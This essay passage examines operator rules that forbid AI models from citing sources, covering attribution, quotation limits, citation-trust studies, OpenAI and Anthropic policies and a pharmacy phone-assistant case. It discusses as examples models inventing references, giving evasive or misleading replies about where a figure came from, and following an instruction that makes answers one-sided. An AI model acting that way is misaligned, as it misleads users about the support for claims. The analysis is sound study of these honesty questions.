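A rule against naming sources can change the meaning of a claim as well as its style. Suppose a company's website says that a bridge is safe. If a model leaves out "the company says", it asserts that the bridge is safe as a fact. This omission distorts the source, because the company can make the claim even if the bridge is unsafe. The words "the company says" cite the source and also warn readers who is making the claim.

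A careful model could avoid this by describing its sources without identifying them, as in "an inspection found" or "the owner says". It could do so under a rule like "Do not list references", but not under "never refer to your sources". Perplexity's ban on mentioning search results was narrower still, because its answers kept their numbered citations.

### What paraphrasing costs a reader

Limits on quotation, such as the ten-word limit for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, are common, usually because of copyright. Anthropic's published prompt for Fable 5.1 restricts song lyrics, but any limit on how much Claude may quote from a web page would probably be in the search guidelines, which the published text seems to leave out.

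In the bridge example, the paraphrase changed "within a year" to "soon". Paraphrases can also change how certain a finding sounds, as Belem and colleagues found. Readers of a paraphrase have to open the source to check for qualifiers that a quotation would have shown.

Checking a paraphrase against its source also takes longer. A reader can find a quoted phrase in a 90-page report by searching for it, but a paraphrase may share no distinctive words with the passage. Software can likewise confirm a quotation by looking for the exact string, whereas checking a paraphrase requires a person or a model judge, and either can be wrong.

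A sensible limit on quotation length avoids most of these problems. The gpt-oss instructions require line numbers, which readers can use to find the source passage. Ten words are also often enough to quote the most important part, since "should be replaced within a year" is only six. An operator could ask the model to use its quoted words for numbers, conditions and expressions of doubt, and to paraphrase the rest.

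### No controlled test of a ban on citations

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of a plain "no citations" rule. Such a test would run one model on the same questions and documents with and without the rule, then compare how accurate the answers were and how many of the sources' qualifiers they kept.

The closest evidence comes from studies of citation requests, but their baseline is a prompt that doesn't mention citations. That differs from a ban because models often cite without being asked, as they did in Naboulsi's experiment. Among the experiments with retrieved material, asking for citations improved accuracy in some and reduced it in others, so reversing their results wouldn't clearly predict the effect of a ban.

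Other evidence suggests that when a model answers from memory, a ban should remove nearly all invented references, but not necessarily the invented facts they would have accompanied. The non-disclosure rule that Zhao and colleagues tested isn't a substitute for a ban, because it left the request for references in place.

A ban on phrases like "according to" might also make answers less complete for reasons unrelated to sourcing, as the bans on commas and "the" did in tests by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues. A good test would therefore include an irrelevant ban for comparison. It should also change figures in the supplied documents. If the answers follow the changed documents equally often under both prompts, the ban has hidden the sources from readers without making the model rely on them less.

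### Readers trust answers with random citations

There is more evidence on how citations affect readers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. The researchers recorded whether people checked the citations and asked them how much they trusted the answers.

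People trusted answers significantly more when the answers included citations, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations reported significantly less trust. Ding and colleagues had predicted this pattern from the idea that trusting someone partly means not monitoring them.

Checking citations may have lowered people's trust, for example by revealing that a citation was irrelevant, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. Participants chose whether to check, so the association between checking and lower trust isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

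Ding and colleagues conclude that citations are important for increasing trust in AI-generated content. But if random citations also raise trust, some of that trust is undeserved. An operator whose citations are often wrong might serve readers better by removing them, so that answers don't look better supported than they are. This wouldn't help readers who check the citations.

### Reasons to forbid citations

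Operators have better reasons for such rules than xAI's employee seems to have had. The clearest case is a voice assistant, because users don't want to hear a web address read aloud or "source three" after every sentence. On a small screen, a dozen citation markers can make a short answer hard to read. Some companies' assistants answer from internal documents that customers can't open, so customers couldn't check the citations. If the product has no search or documents, forbidding references is a reasonable way to avoid invented ones.

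Copyright justifies limiting quotation, but it is a poor reason to hide where information came from. It mainly restricts copying a work's wording, and a report's title is almost none of that wording. A publisher may have more cause to complain if a model closely paraphrases its article without naming it than if the model names it.

Most of the good reasons for forbidding citations concern what the user sees or hears, which software can handle. The model can write its citations as usual, and the product can remove them before converting the text to speech, or put them behind a button. The operator then still has a record of the sources for each answer. The model may still need an instruction to describe its sources in words, such as "the company says", so that a spoken answer attributes its claims after the citations are removed.

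### What model makers let operators forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both let operators impose rules like these. They differ somewhat in how they describe what the user is still owed.

OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement for situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within limits set by OpenAI, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. The update also dropped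 most of OpenAI's own style rules.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. A developer's instruction still outranks a user's, so a user can't cancel a developer's ban on citations by asking for them. In an earlier version, OpenAI (2025) justifies this latitude partly by arguing that developers who restrict users too much will lose them to competitors. That argument works for restrictions users notice, such as a refusal to answer, but it is much weaker for a rule like Grok's, which makes an answer one-sided without making it look restricted.

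Honesty and transparency are among the five values in the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Newsroom America summarizes them as being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a new section on context covers earlier conversations, files and tool results, and says the model should answer fully and correctly when asked how it used them.

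OpenAI makes stronger promises about its own products. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI pledges never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, which would seem to rule out an instruction like Grok's. The 2025 text also promises ChatGPT's users easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. It encourages outside developers to follow the same principle but doesn't require it. Mowshowitz reports that the new version keeps these principles unchanged.

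Anthropic's constitution lets operators restrict what Claude discusses and have it withhold some information, as long as there is plausibly a legitimate business reason. But Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. Operators also can't have Claude deceive users against their interests through false statements or selective emphasis.

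These documents describe what the companies want, and the models don't always comply. OpenAI says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s on the company's own test of how well they follow the Spec.

### A caller asks where a medical figure comes from

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a telephone assistant whose system prompt includes the rule "Never mention or cite sources." The assistant tells a caller that about 8% of people who take a certain tablet get headaches, and the caller asks where that figure comes from. Which replies are honest depends on whether the figure came from a leaflet the pharmacy supplied or from the model's training.

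| Possible reply | If the figure is in the leaflet | If the model remembered it |
|---|---|---|
| I can't name sources on this line, but a pharmacist can check the figure for you. | Honest, and follows the rule | Misleading, because it implies that there is a source to name |
| The leaflet that comes with the tablets gives that figure. | Honest, but breaks the rule | Invented |
| I didn't look that figure up, so please check it with a pharmacist. | False | Honest, and follows the rule |
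| That's a well-established figure. | Evasive, and possibly false | Evasive, and possibly false |

If the figure is in the leaflet, Anthropic's constitution clearly permits the first reply. The pharmacy could have a legitimate reason for its rule, and the caller learns that the assistant is withholding something and can ask a pharmacist for it. The last reply would please the caller more, but it uses a vague assurance to hide that the assistant isn't answering the question.

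The OpenAI document is harder to apply. The pharmacy's rule outranks the caller's request, which favours the first reply. But the model used the leaflet as context, and the new section calls for a full and correct answer about such context, which favours naming the leaflet. If the section is a default, as most of the document is, the pharmacy's explicit ban probably takes precedence. The purpose of the ban matters too. Mowshowitz describes an extended passage on following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. If the pharmacy only wanted to keep references out of ordinary speech, a short answer to a direct question would respect the spirit of its rule, though the model has to guess that purpose from the rule's five words.

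If the model remembered the figure, it can follow the rule and still answer honestly under either document, because it has no source to withhold. It only has to say it didn't look the figure up. It should arguably have said so before the caller asked, since a wrong figure could affect whether someone takes a medicine.

All this assumes that the model can tell where the figure came from. It can reread the leaflet and confirm that the figure is there, but it may still have produced the figure from memory, as in what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. "The leaflet gives that figure" is therefore safer to say than "I got that figure from the leaflet", and the caller can check only the first.

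The pharmacy could avoid this problem with a more precise instruction, such as "Don't read out references. If a caller asks where a figure comes from, name the document briefly, or say that you didn't look it up." This keeps calls uncluttered and still gives a caller worried about headaches something to check.
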